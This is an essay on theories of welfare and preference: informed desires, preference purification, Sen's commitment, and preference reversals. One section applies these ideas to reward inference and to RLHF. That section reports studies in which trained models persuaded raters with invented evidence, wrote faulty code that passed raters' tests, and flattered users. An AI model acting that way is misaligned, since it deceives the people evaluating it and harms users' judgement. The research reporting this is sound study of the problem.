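All these objections except the last concern the informed person, so one response is to drop her and return to actual desires. According to Heathwood, who defends this position, many writers consider defective desires a decisive objection to it, and Robert Adams calls them "the gravest disadvantage" of such theories. But a theory of actual desires can explain many mistakes by the other desires they frustrate, as Heathwood's cherry pie example showed.

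A harder case for this theory is something a person has never thought to want. In Sobel's example, he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. He may have no present desire for pineapple, yet it seems that some would do him good. A defender of Heathwood's kind of theory can reply that once he is eating it, he will have an actual desire for the taste to continue, and that the theory can count future desires along with present ones.

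That answer is plausible for fruit, but many choices change what people want, and the theory then has to compare lives in which the same person has different desires. The answer doesn't help with the grass counter either, since he actually wants to count grass.

### What Arneson gave up

Arneson says his doctoral dissertation, none of which he published, criticised Rawls for failing to put an objective account of well-being at the centre of his theory of justice. Arneson later defended informed preferences, and when he changed his mind about them, he was partly returning to his earlier view.

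In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) rejected every version of the view that welfare is the satisfaction of desires or preferences, including his own version. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) reconstructs his reasons. One comes from the case of the grass counter, which Arneson used to distinguish having the right to run your own life from being right about what is good for you. Another is that some people might be so damaged by injustice that they would endorse their narrow desires even with full information.

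A further reason is that some desires have nothing to do with the person's own good. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, wanting very much for him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger is later cured, this seems to do Parfit no good. We could count only desires about a person's own life, but someone's desire to give up her life for others is about her own life, and satisfying it is hardly to her advantage. If we let each person decide which of her desires bear on her welfare, she must already have some idea of welfare apart from desire, so the definition becomes circular. This objection applies to Arneson's own earlier view, which counted only self-interested preferences. He admitted that an objective list does not entirely avoid the problem, because the list may include satisfying a person's important aims, and someone must then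 say which aims count.

Arneson also denied that a person has to value something for it to be good for her. Suppose Samantha has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson held that the achievement still makes her life better, though it would do so even more if she could appreciate it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a compromise in which an item on the list benefits someone only if she would not rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha's poem would presumably qualify, because she would give up her theory after a little thought. But the compromise lets a person's reflective judgement rule items out, so its defenders have to say how much reflection is enough. This is a milder version of the problem Sobel raised about full information.

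The list Arneson later adopted includes enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, and relationships of love and friendship. He favours a bare list, without minimum levels or extra credit for a life that starts badly and ends well. He concedes that how to decide what belongs on the list and how to weigh the items against each other are both big questions.

Arneson's other change of mind that year had little to do with preferences. In *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted*, Arneson (1999) considered Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's criticisms of the idea that justice requires equal opportunity for welfare, and abandoned the idea. He was persuaded by an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Bert has had a fair share of opportunities, rides his motorcycle recklessly in a deserted place without insurance, and will spend the rest of his life in a vegetative state unless he has a cheap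 operation. Equal opportunity implies that we owe him nothing more. Arneson came to think that we should help, and that the moral value of a benefit depends on how large it is, how badly the person's life would otherwise go, and how deserving the person is. Someone could accept or reject this view whether or not they measure benefits by informed preferences.

### A pill that changes what you want

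Arneson returned to desire theories in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from it. Arneson imagines he is married to Sam, attached to particular family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly and painlessly replace these desires with a few that are easier to satisfy, such as watching television. If welfare is the total satisfaction of a person's desires over a lifetime, he should take the pill.

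A desire theorist could add a rule about how desires have to form, perhaps counting only those that grew out of experience and reflection. This would exclude any desire that came from a pill. Arneson argued that such rules do not save the theory. A rule that looks only at the process would wrongly exclude a love of music that a drug had awakened in a listless man, and wrongly allow a taste for nothing but television that someone had drifted into over the years. If we instead approve of a process because it tends to produce desires for worthwhile things, we are relying on a standard of worth that doesn't come from desire.

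Another explanation for why Arneson should refuse the pill is that he doesn't want to become someone who cares only about television. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows why a preference theory should take such wishes seriously and why doing so creates problems for the theory. He uses "limited preferences" for a person's rankings of situations with her tastes and values held fixed. Her "extended preferences" also rank combinations of a situation with the tastes and values she might have in it.

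People care a great deal about the second element in these combinations. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants to go on caring about it, and being a loving partner includes doing what is needed to keep loving. A person who ranked her possible values only by how easy they were to satisfy would not really be committed to anything. Voorhoeve concludes that a preference measure of welfare should use extended preferences.

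His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would lose interest in art and then succeed as a banker. Paul's preferences are already well informed and self-interested, as in Arneson's early definition. We can measure them with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. We assign 1 to the combination of career and values that Paul likes best, being a successful artist who loves art, and 0 to the one he likes least, being a struggling artist with a banker's values. His present life is worth 0.8 to him, because he is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance of the worst. Being a successful banker with a banker's values is worth only 0.3 to him now, but if he became that banker, he would give the same life a 1.

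Suppose we measure Paul's welfare at each time by the preferences he has then. Going to business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, which counts as an improvement even though he thinks, when he has to decide, that it would be a disaster. This measure ignores his wish to remain someone who loves art. If we instead always use the preferences he has before business school, we respect that wish. But once he is a contented banker, we have to use values he no longer holds to judge that he is badly off and would gain by changing back.

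Voorhoeve also considers averaging the two sets of preferences, weighted by how long Paul holds each. If he spends thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, his artistic values get three times the weight. The average could then imply that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him throughout his ten years as a banker, even if he saw no point in them.

The 0.8 and the 1 belong to different scales, so calling the change an improvement assumes that the top of the banker's scale is as good for Paul as the top of the artist's. If we lined up the scales differently, the change might not count as an improvement. But the artist and the banker would still disagree about which life is better, and neither need have made a mistake. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated Paul, and people's values sometimes change just because they make new friends or grow older.

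A defender could accept that business school is good for Paul by one set of preferences and bad by the other, with no further fact about which set is right. But then Paul couldn't use his preferences to decide whether to go. This would make Arneson's decision trees awkward to use, because taking one path rather than another may change the preferences we use to compare the paths.

The trouble arises only when extended preferences change. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at her favourite fish restaurant. By her birthday, she would rather have steak. We can easily compare the two dinners because her extended preferences stay the same. She still ranks every combination of food and taste by how much pleasure it would give her, and on that ranking she should have the steak.

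## Can informed preferences be worked out from mistaken choices?

Ron was a made-up example, so Harsanyi could stipulate that Ron's informed preference was for medicine A. With real people, we have to infer informed preferences only from what they choose and say, often while they are misinformed.

This is hard because a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, as Hausman's example of the man who ordered fish showed. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, wonders how much this matters to working economists, since they mostly study situations in which beliefs are fixed. That defence is reasonable if the fixed beliefs are true, but it doesn't help with the care worker, who consistently and wrongly believes that the senior post pays no more than her own.

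Sometimes we can correct for a false belief if we know what kind of mistake the person is making. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin imagine a man who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He can choose to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, or the other way round. He puts the blueberries on tails. After six tails in a row, he puts them on heads. If he believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely (the gambler's fallacy), he is putting the blueberries on the side he expects to come up, so he must like them more. But if he just enjoys betting that a run will end, we can't infer from his choices which berries he prefers.

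If we assume he only wants money, we could find out which by having him bet money and inferring his beliefs from his bets, as Savage did. We know how often coins land tails, so we can identify the mistake and work out what he would have chosen without it.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from rational choice theory, have tried to correct for other failings besides false beliefs. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves", meaning roughly by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway,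 because their choices depend on where she puts the food.

Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct people's preferences without their mistakes "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate the difficulty with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

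Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method for such cases. They separate a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the layout of a counter. If she ranks two options the same way in all conditions, they accept that ranking. Otherwise, they look for suspect choices to discard, meaning those made when something impaired her ability to take in information, process it or carry out her decision.

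Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Either way, she prefers the mug to $2, and $10 to the mug. But she would choose $5 over the mug, and if she already owned the mug, she would refuse to sell it for $5. Neither situation makes it hard for her to think, so Bernheim and Rangel's method has no suspect choice to discard and doesn't settle whether she prefers the mug or $5.

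Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker offered a bolder method for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers contradict each other. The doctor can fit them to prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes the distortion and the extra weight, and treats what remains as the patient's real preferences. This gives the doctor an answer only by assuming that the patient ought to obey expected utility theory, which defenders of the Allais choices deny. Hausman himself dismissed the method as question-begging.

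### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification treats a person as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing this. They argue that the methods work only if everyone can form consistent preferences that don't depend on context, and that psychology gives no reason to think everyone can.

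They imagine a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine someone with Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, who has read everything, never loses concentration and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth, so his reasoning may not settle which to choose. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and acting on that feeling would not break any rule of reasoning. So even a perfect reasoner's choice might depend on the display, and Joe may have no hidden preference for the director to discover.

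If we insist that a rational person must have complete preferences, the perfect reasoner would have to choose cake or fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But we might have no way of knowing which he would choose, and it would be odd to call his arbitrary choice Joe's real preference.

Some economists might look for the rational agent in what psychologists call System 2, which is slow and reflective, rather than in System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and probably serves mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty, so we shouldn't assume that it has a full set of preferences of its own. This evolutionary argument is rather speculative, but anyone who wants to correct Joe's choices by appealing to such preferences has to show that they exist.

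Hausman agreed that there is no inner rational agent, but denied that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retold the story without the word "binges" in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*. Their Joe values his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror. If he had left too much of his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that instead. We could ask him which of these moods reflects his true self, but his answer might also depend on his mood.

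Both sides are right about some people. If Joe regrets every cake, throws away the ones in his fridge and asks his friends to stop him buying more, we don't need a theory of inner agents to see what he wants. If he is torn, there may be no informed preference to find. The objection also does little to weaken the case for correcting plain factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it has to for the same energy. The care worker's belief about the salary is a mistake of this kind. Deciding how much the extra money should count against leaving her residents is more like choosing between cake and fruit.

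Sugden would rather judge economic policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever their preferences are. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, concedes that preference-based methods face serious problems but argues that Sugden's alternative is no more reliable. Sugden compares two sets of opportunities only when one includes everything in the other and more. For example, a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa offers more than a menu of tea and coffee. But it seems we would need to know what people like before we could say whether a menu of tea and coffee is better than one of cocoa and lemonade.

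### A reward and its opposite

AI researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a more general version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. We see only her behaviour and have to infer both from it.

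Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and is good at getting what she wants | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| She wants coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless |

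If R is the reward function in the first row, the second row is −R. Someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R will always act alike, because reversing the sign of every reward turns the highest into the lowest. Observing more choices doesn't help us tell them apart. Suppose we add cocoa, worth 0.5 under R and −0.5 under −R, and take away the tea. The maximiser picks cocoa because 0.5 is more than 0, and the minimiser picks it because −0.5 is less than 0.

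Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumption about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The proof is very short, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. This problem is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. If a woman turns left and reaches a bakery, moving the bakery could show whether she wanted to reach it or just to turn left, but only if we assume that she is fairly good at getting what she wants.

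An assistant that made no assumptions about the planner could therefore do very badly. Suppose it must bring the woman tea or coffee, and each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it always brings tea, and tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, it falls short of the best choice by 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin to decide, it gets 0 on average instead of 1, a loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in general, no way of acting can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

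Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. "She doesn't care, and this is what she does" is little more than such a description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her desires and biases would have to be more complicated. We can also turn any explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner, which barely lengthens the program.

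The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, but that person would already have to know which account was realistic.

Our existing beliefs about people lead us to reject the idea that the woman wants coffee but perversely drinks tea, and an AI system would have to start with some of the same beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". They still assume that the woman has a true reward function, even if nobody can identify it. Infante and colleagues doubt that such a thing exists, at least for people like Joe.

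### Assuming how people go wrong

People often judge each other to be irrational, and their judgments often agree, so they must share many assumptions about what a mistake looks like. Researchers can write some of these assumptions into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. These methods can work well when people have the biases that the researchers included, but they don't correct for other biases.

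A more systematic approach is resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this approach includes mental effort in the person's utility function, so that she weighs better decisions against the effort of making them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour it because it explains many apparently separate biases in the same way. For example, acting out of habit saves the effort of planning when time is short.

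The Boltzmann rule also gives a reason to put more weight on choices that people have thought about. Suppose we want to know which of two flats a man prefers, and we assume that one is better for him by exactly 1 unit of utility. Each choice then multiplies the odds in favour of the flat he picks by exp(β), where β measures how reliably he chooses. Say β is 0.5 when he is in a hurry and 2 when he has thought for an hour. Three hurried choices of flat A multiply the odds in its favour by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. One choice of flat B after an hour's thought multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(2), or about 7.4, so it outweighs the three hurried choices. Even after an hour's thought, though, he may pick the wrong flat if he has the wrong figure for the rent.

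Some recent models also deal with false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose beliefs are biased because their memory is limited. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for situations in which a person's actions would reveal the most about limits such as how far ahead she plans. Such inference can take a lot of computing. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computing required grows with the number of possible goals times the planning effort allowed at each step times the number of steps. With 1,000 possible goals, 50 units of effort and 20 steps, that is up to a million units. The program therefore considers only goals that the person's actions suggest. In a game of spelling words with lettered blocks, putting "i" on top of "n" might suggest "pink".

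These methods are still at an early stage. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers which parts of a scene a driver tends to overlook. The researchers used traffic situations recorded on real roads, but they simulated the driving behaviour with the same kind of model that they then fitted. This is a sensible first test, though it doesn't show that real drivers make mistakes in the way the model describes.

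Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to resource-rational analysis. The analysis can rule out the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants only by assuming that people try to get what they want within their limits, which seems a good assumption for most people. A researcher must also decide which demands on people's time and effort to count. If Joe picks the cake at the front, he may have found it too much effort to look further along the counter, or he may have wanted cake.

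### When raters are wrong

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually make a much simpler assumption, that raters' mistakes are random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of comparisons grows, but shared mistakes don't. If nine raters in ten prefer a wrong answer because they share a misconception, the Bradley–Terry rule will score that answer ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the alternative. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

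In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) make the same point about biases familiar from opinion surveys. People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and they favour the first or last item in a list. Rodemann and colleagues would rather train AI systems on explicit principles where possible, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. But as the dispute over the Allais choices showed, people disagree about the principles too, so developers would still have to decide whose to use.

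Some experiments use questions with known answers, which lets researchers measure how often raters are wrong. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the raters' tests. We can be fairly confident that these approvals went against the raters' informed preferences, because the raters were trying to identify correct answers. With more time, they would probably have caught more of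 the errors.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons and found that raters were also more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the other training signals that had kept this tendency in check.

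Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed personal conflicts with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the agreeable answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Unlike Wen's experiment, these had no correct answers to check the ratings against. If participants knew how the flattery affected them, some might stop liking it and others might still want it, but we can't tell from their ratings who would do which.

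Several kinds of help reduce raters' factual errors. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. People answered 60% correctly without help, and 88% correctly when two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from the text. That year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

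Help seems to work less well when people already hold a false belief. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who were more likely to be wrong initially.

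## Do choices show what people value?

The raters in Wen's experiment made factual mistakes that researchers could find by checking the answers. Sen's criticism of revealed preference applies even to people who have their facts right. Someone's choice may not reveal her reason for it, and an observer who guesses the wrong reason will misjudge what she cares about and what she will do next.

### Acting against one's own interest

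In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen asked why economists believed the weak axiom when they had hardly tested it. He thought they found it plausible because they already assumed that shoppers acted on preferences. Someone who didn't assume this would have no reason to expect a shopper's purchases on Tuesday to be consistent with her purchases on Monday.

One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two accomplices separately. If both confess, each serves ten years, and if neither does, each serves two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twenty. Each man shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner. Each may still care most about his own sentence, though going by their choices alone, we might conclude that they don't mind prison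 or that each cares as much about the other's sentence as about his own. By acting as if they had different preferences, both get the outcome they prefer, two years rather than ten.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, summed up the earlier paper by saying that revealed preference assumes too little, because there is other evidence of what people want, such as what they say. He said it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

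Sen also explained why economic theory easily makes everyone look selfish. If utility is defined as a number that represents a person's choices, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. The only claim left to test is that people choose consistently, and testing it is difficult. Tastes change, and people also like variety, so choosing fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday is not inconsistent. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory could not be refuted, some who thought it could be but had not been, and some who thought it obviously false.

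Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment to describe what the definition hides. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern for the victims is sympathy, and you would feel better if the torture stopped. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. In the narrow sense, a person acts from commitment when she expects to end up worse off than if she had done something else she could have done. Sen's broader sense also covers someone who does her duty when it is best for her, provided she would still have done it in at least some circumstances where it was not.

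He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, even though he wanted the large one.

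Sen complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual behavior. He wrote that if the person they imagine has no use for the differences between these, "he must be a bit of a fool".

Hausman's definition of preference seems to answer this. If a preference is a judgement that takes everything into account, it already includes duties and promises, so someone who acts on a commitment is doing what she prefers. Sen called such acts counter-preferential, but he had no strong views about how the word "preference" should be used. He objected to using two definitions in one argument, so that "preferred" means "chosen" at the start and "better for her" at the end, and Hausman would agree. Anyone who argues that an AI system benefits people because it gives them what they choose makes the same mistake.

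Even a ranking that takes everything into account leaves out why a person ranks things as she does. Two care workers might both turn down a senior post for the sake of their residents, one because she would be unhappy to see them badly looked after, the other because she has promised the residents' families that she will stay. If an excellent replacement turns up, the first can take the post without worrying about the residents, but the second is still bound by her promise. An assistant that recorded only that both women preferred to stay would wrongly predict the same choice for both.

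### Rankings of rankings

Sen proposed that we represent a person by several rankings of the same actions, and then rank those rankings. Ranking A orders the actions by her own welfare. Ranking B is what A would be without sympathy, counting only her separate interests. Ranking C is the one her actual choices follow, if they follow any. Ranking M is the most moral, according to some moral view. If that view places M first, then C, then A, then B, her choices fall short of the moral ideal but are morally better than pursuing her own welfare, which is in turn better than pursuing only her separate interests.

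The same device can express wishes about one's own tastes. Sen's examples include wishing one liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that such a wish can affect what someone does. A woman who likes lamb better may order the vegetarian dish because she would rather be a person who orders it. If we knew only what she ordered, we would conclude that she no longer likes lamb better.

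Choices can reveal only ranking C, and only if they are orderly. To learn the other rankings, we have to ask people, or they have to examine themselves. Sen saw this as an opportunity, because people's answers can also show how far apart the options are. Suppose the nurse who ranks a hospital job above one in a care home, and the care home above a call centre, is ranking her own welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would measure the gaps between the jobs by offering her lotteries. Sen would show her two wrong versions of her ranking, one with the top two jobs swapped and one with the bottom two swapped, and ask which is closer to the truth. If she picks the one with the top two swapped, the hospital and the care home must be closer together than the care home and the call centre. With more options, her answers can place each one more exactly. Unlike the lotteries, this method does not mix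 up how good the jobs are for her with how she feels about risk, though it does rely on her having a fairly fine sense of which wrong ranking is nearer.

Sen admitted that commitment matters little in most shopping, apart from the occasional boycott. He thought it mattered a good deal in voting, in paying for shared goods such as parks, and at work, because employers cannot watch people closely enough to reward all their effort. It also matters when people rate chatbot answers. A rater whom nobody checks could finish sooner by clicking at random. If she reads both answers carefully and applies the company's guidelines, her choice partly reflects her sense of duty and the guidelines, and may not show which answer she would have wanted herself.

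*Amartya Sen's commitments* also acknowledges the proposal's main weakness, which is that nobody has a good theory of how people combine principles, loyalties and self-interest into a decision. Sen said he was offering a structure rather than a theory. A structure with four rankings can describe almost anyone, so it makes few predictions until somebody specifies which ranking will determine the choice.

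### The last apple

Commitment is compatible with perfectly consistent choices. Sen's later argument concerns choices that look inconsistent. He imagines a guest at a dinner table with a fruit basket:

| What she can have | What she takes |
|---|---|
| x: nothing; y: an apple | x |
| x: nothing; y: an apple; z: another apple | y |

A polite person leaves the only apple in a basket for somebody else, but if there are two, she can take one without depriving anyone.

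The guest's choices violate a condition economists call contraction consistency, or condition α. If someone chooses an option from a menu, she should still choose it when other options are removed. The guest takes y from the menu of x, y and z, but takes x when z is removed. She also violates the weak axiom, because she chooses y when she could have had x, and then x when she could have had y. No utility function describes her choices, since it would have to give y a higher number than x for the larger menu and a lower one for the smaller. Removing z reverses how she ranks x and y, which is called menu dependence.

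She is not irrational, because she is following a sensible rule, which is to take an apple if that leaves one for somebody else. She could explain the rule, and she would apply it to biscuits too. She likes apples just as much whichever menu she is offered, but the larger menu changes how taking one would affect the other guests.

A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to come home for tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have declined both. His opinion of tea would be the same, but he would have learned something about his host. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner offered chicken or steak chooses the chicken, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, because a kitchen that can cook frogs' legs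 can probably cook steak well. Two years later, Luce published a rule for choice probabilities that assumes a third option never affects the odds between two others.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of judging whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices is "essentially confused". Statements can contradict each other, but choices are not statements. If a guest takes an apple on one occasion and leaves the last one on another, we need to know about her aims, values or manners before we can say whether she has been inconsistent. If she were only trying to eat as much fruit as possible, leaving the last apple would be a mistake.

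### Is the last apple a different option?

The usual reply is that Sen describes the options badly. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so they are different options. The guest then has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: taking an apple when another is left, taking nothing, taking the last apple. This reply is right about the guest, and Broome defended transitivity against Temkin in much the same way.

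But redescribing options freely creates the same problem here as before. If "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was cocoa" count as different options, even the woman whose ranking of tea, coffee and cocoa formed a loop becomes consistent, and we learn nothing about a person by finding that her choices are consistent.

The new ranking also makes preferences harder to learn from behaviour. The guest would presumably rather take an apple when another is left than take the last one. But nobody can offer her that choice, because the basket can't hold both one apple and two apples. The ranking therefore includes comparisons that no choice could reveal, and we would have to ask her about them.

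We could allow only redescriptions that mark a difference worth caring about. This would count manners but not the mere fact that the shop also had cocoa. The rule is sensible, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Sen claimed that we cannot do without such a judgement, so this reply saves the axiom by accepting most of his argument.

Pattanaik and Xu (2009) develop a general framework for these criticisms, in which it matters whether options can be told apart and whether a person's criteria and information depend on the menu. The menu changes the guest's criteria and the tea drinker's information. Whether an observer can distinguish the last apple from any other depends in practice on how the data is designed. Suppose a household robot records only whether the guest took an apple, and she dines equally often with one apple in the basket and with two. She always takes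 an apple when there are two and never when there is one, so she takes one half the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, odds of one to one mean a utility gap of ln 1, which is 0, so the robot would infer that she is indifferent between an apple and nothing. If it had also recorded the number of apples, it could have predicted every choice.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

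Sen invented his guest as an example of someone with a good reason for reversing her choice. Experiments with real people have produced reversals that are much harder to defend.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. Later, the students stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet over it.

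These answers can't all reflect one ranking. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. If she prices them honestly, the long shot is worth more to her than the safer bet, yet she prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader could buy the safer bet from her for $4, sell her the long shot for $5, and then let her swap it for the safer bet. She would end up with the bet she started with and a dollar less.

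The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the result had no bearing on economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including that the students had nothing at stake, that they were overstating their prices as people do when they bargain, and that the experimenters were psychologists, whom students might expect to deceive them. They then designed an experiment to rule out as many of these as they could. Some participants received a flat fee, while others played a bet for real money under rules that made it best to state an honest price. Participants on a flat fee who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the long shot in 56% of cases. Those who chose the safer bet when playing for money did so in 70%. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer in both groups, so random carelessness does not explain the pattern. Grether and Plott conceded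 that the results were inconsistent with preference theory, although they saw no better theory.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what caused most of these reversals. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices. If the student above would rather have $4.50 than the long shot, her price of $5 was too high by her own standards. Overpricing the long shot alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and circular choices for only about a tenth. They argued that people who have to answer in dollars focus more on the dollar prize than on the odds. On this account, most people ranked the two bets fairly consistently when choosing between them, and asking for a price distorted that ranking.

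Choices, like prices, can be distorted. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and result in 500 accident deaths a year, while the other would cost $12 million and result in 570. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Another group saw the same figures without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of this group gave a figure above $55 million, so nearly all the rest implied that saving 70 more lives was not worth another $43 million.

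It is not obvious which answer is mistaken, because both formats bring out something people really care about. People who choose between the programmes may be following a principle that lives come before money, and would be ashamed to pick the one that saves fewer lives. People who fill in a number have to trade lives for money, and perhaps they think harder about what else the money could do.

### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

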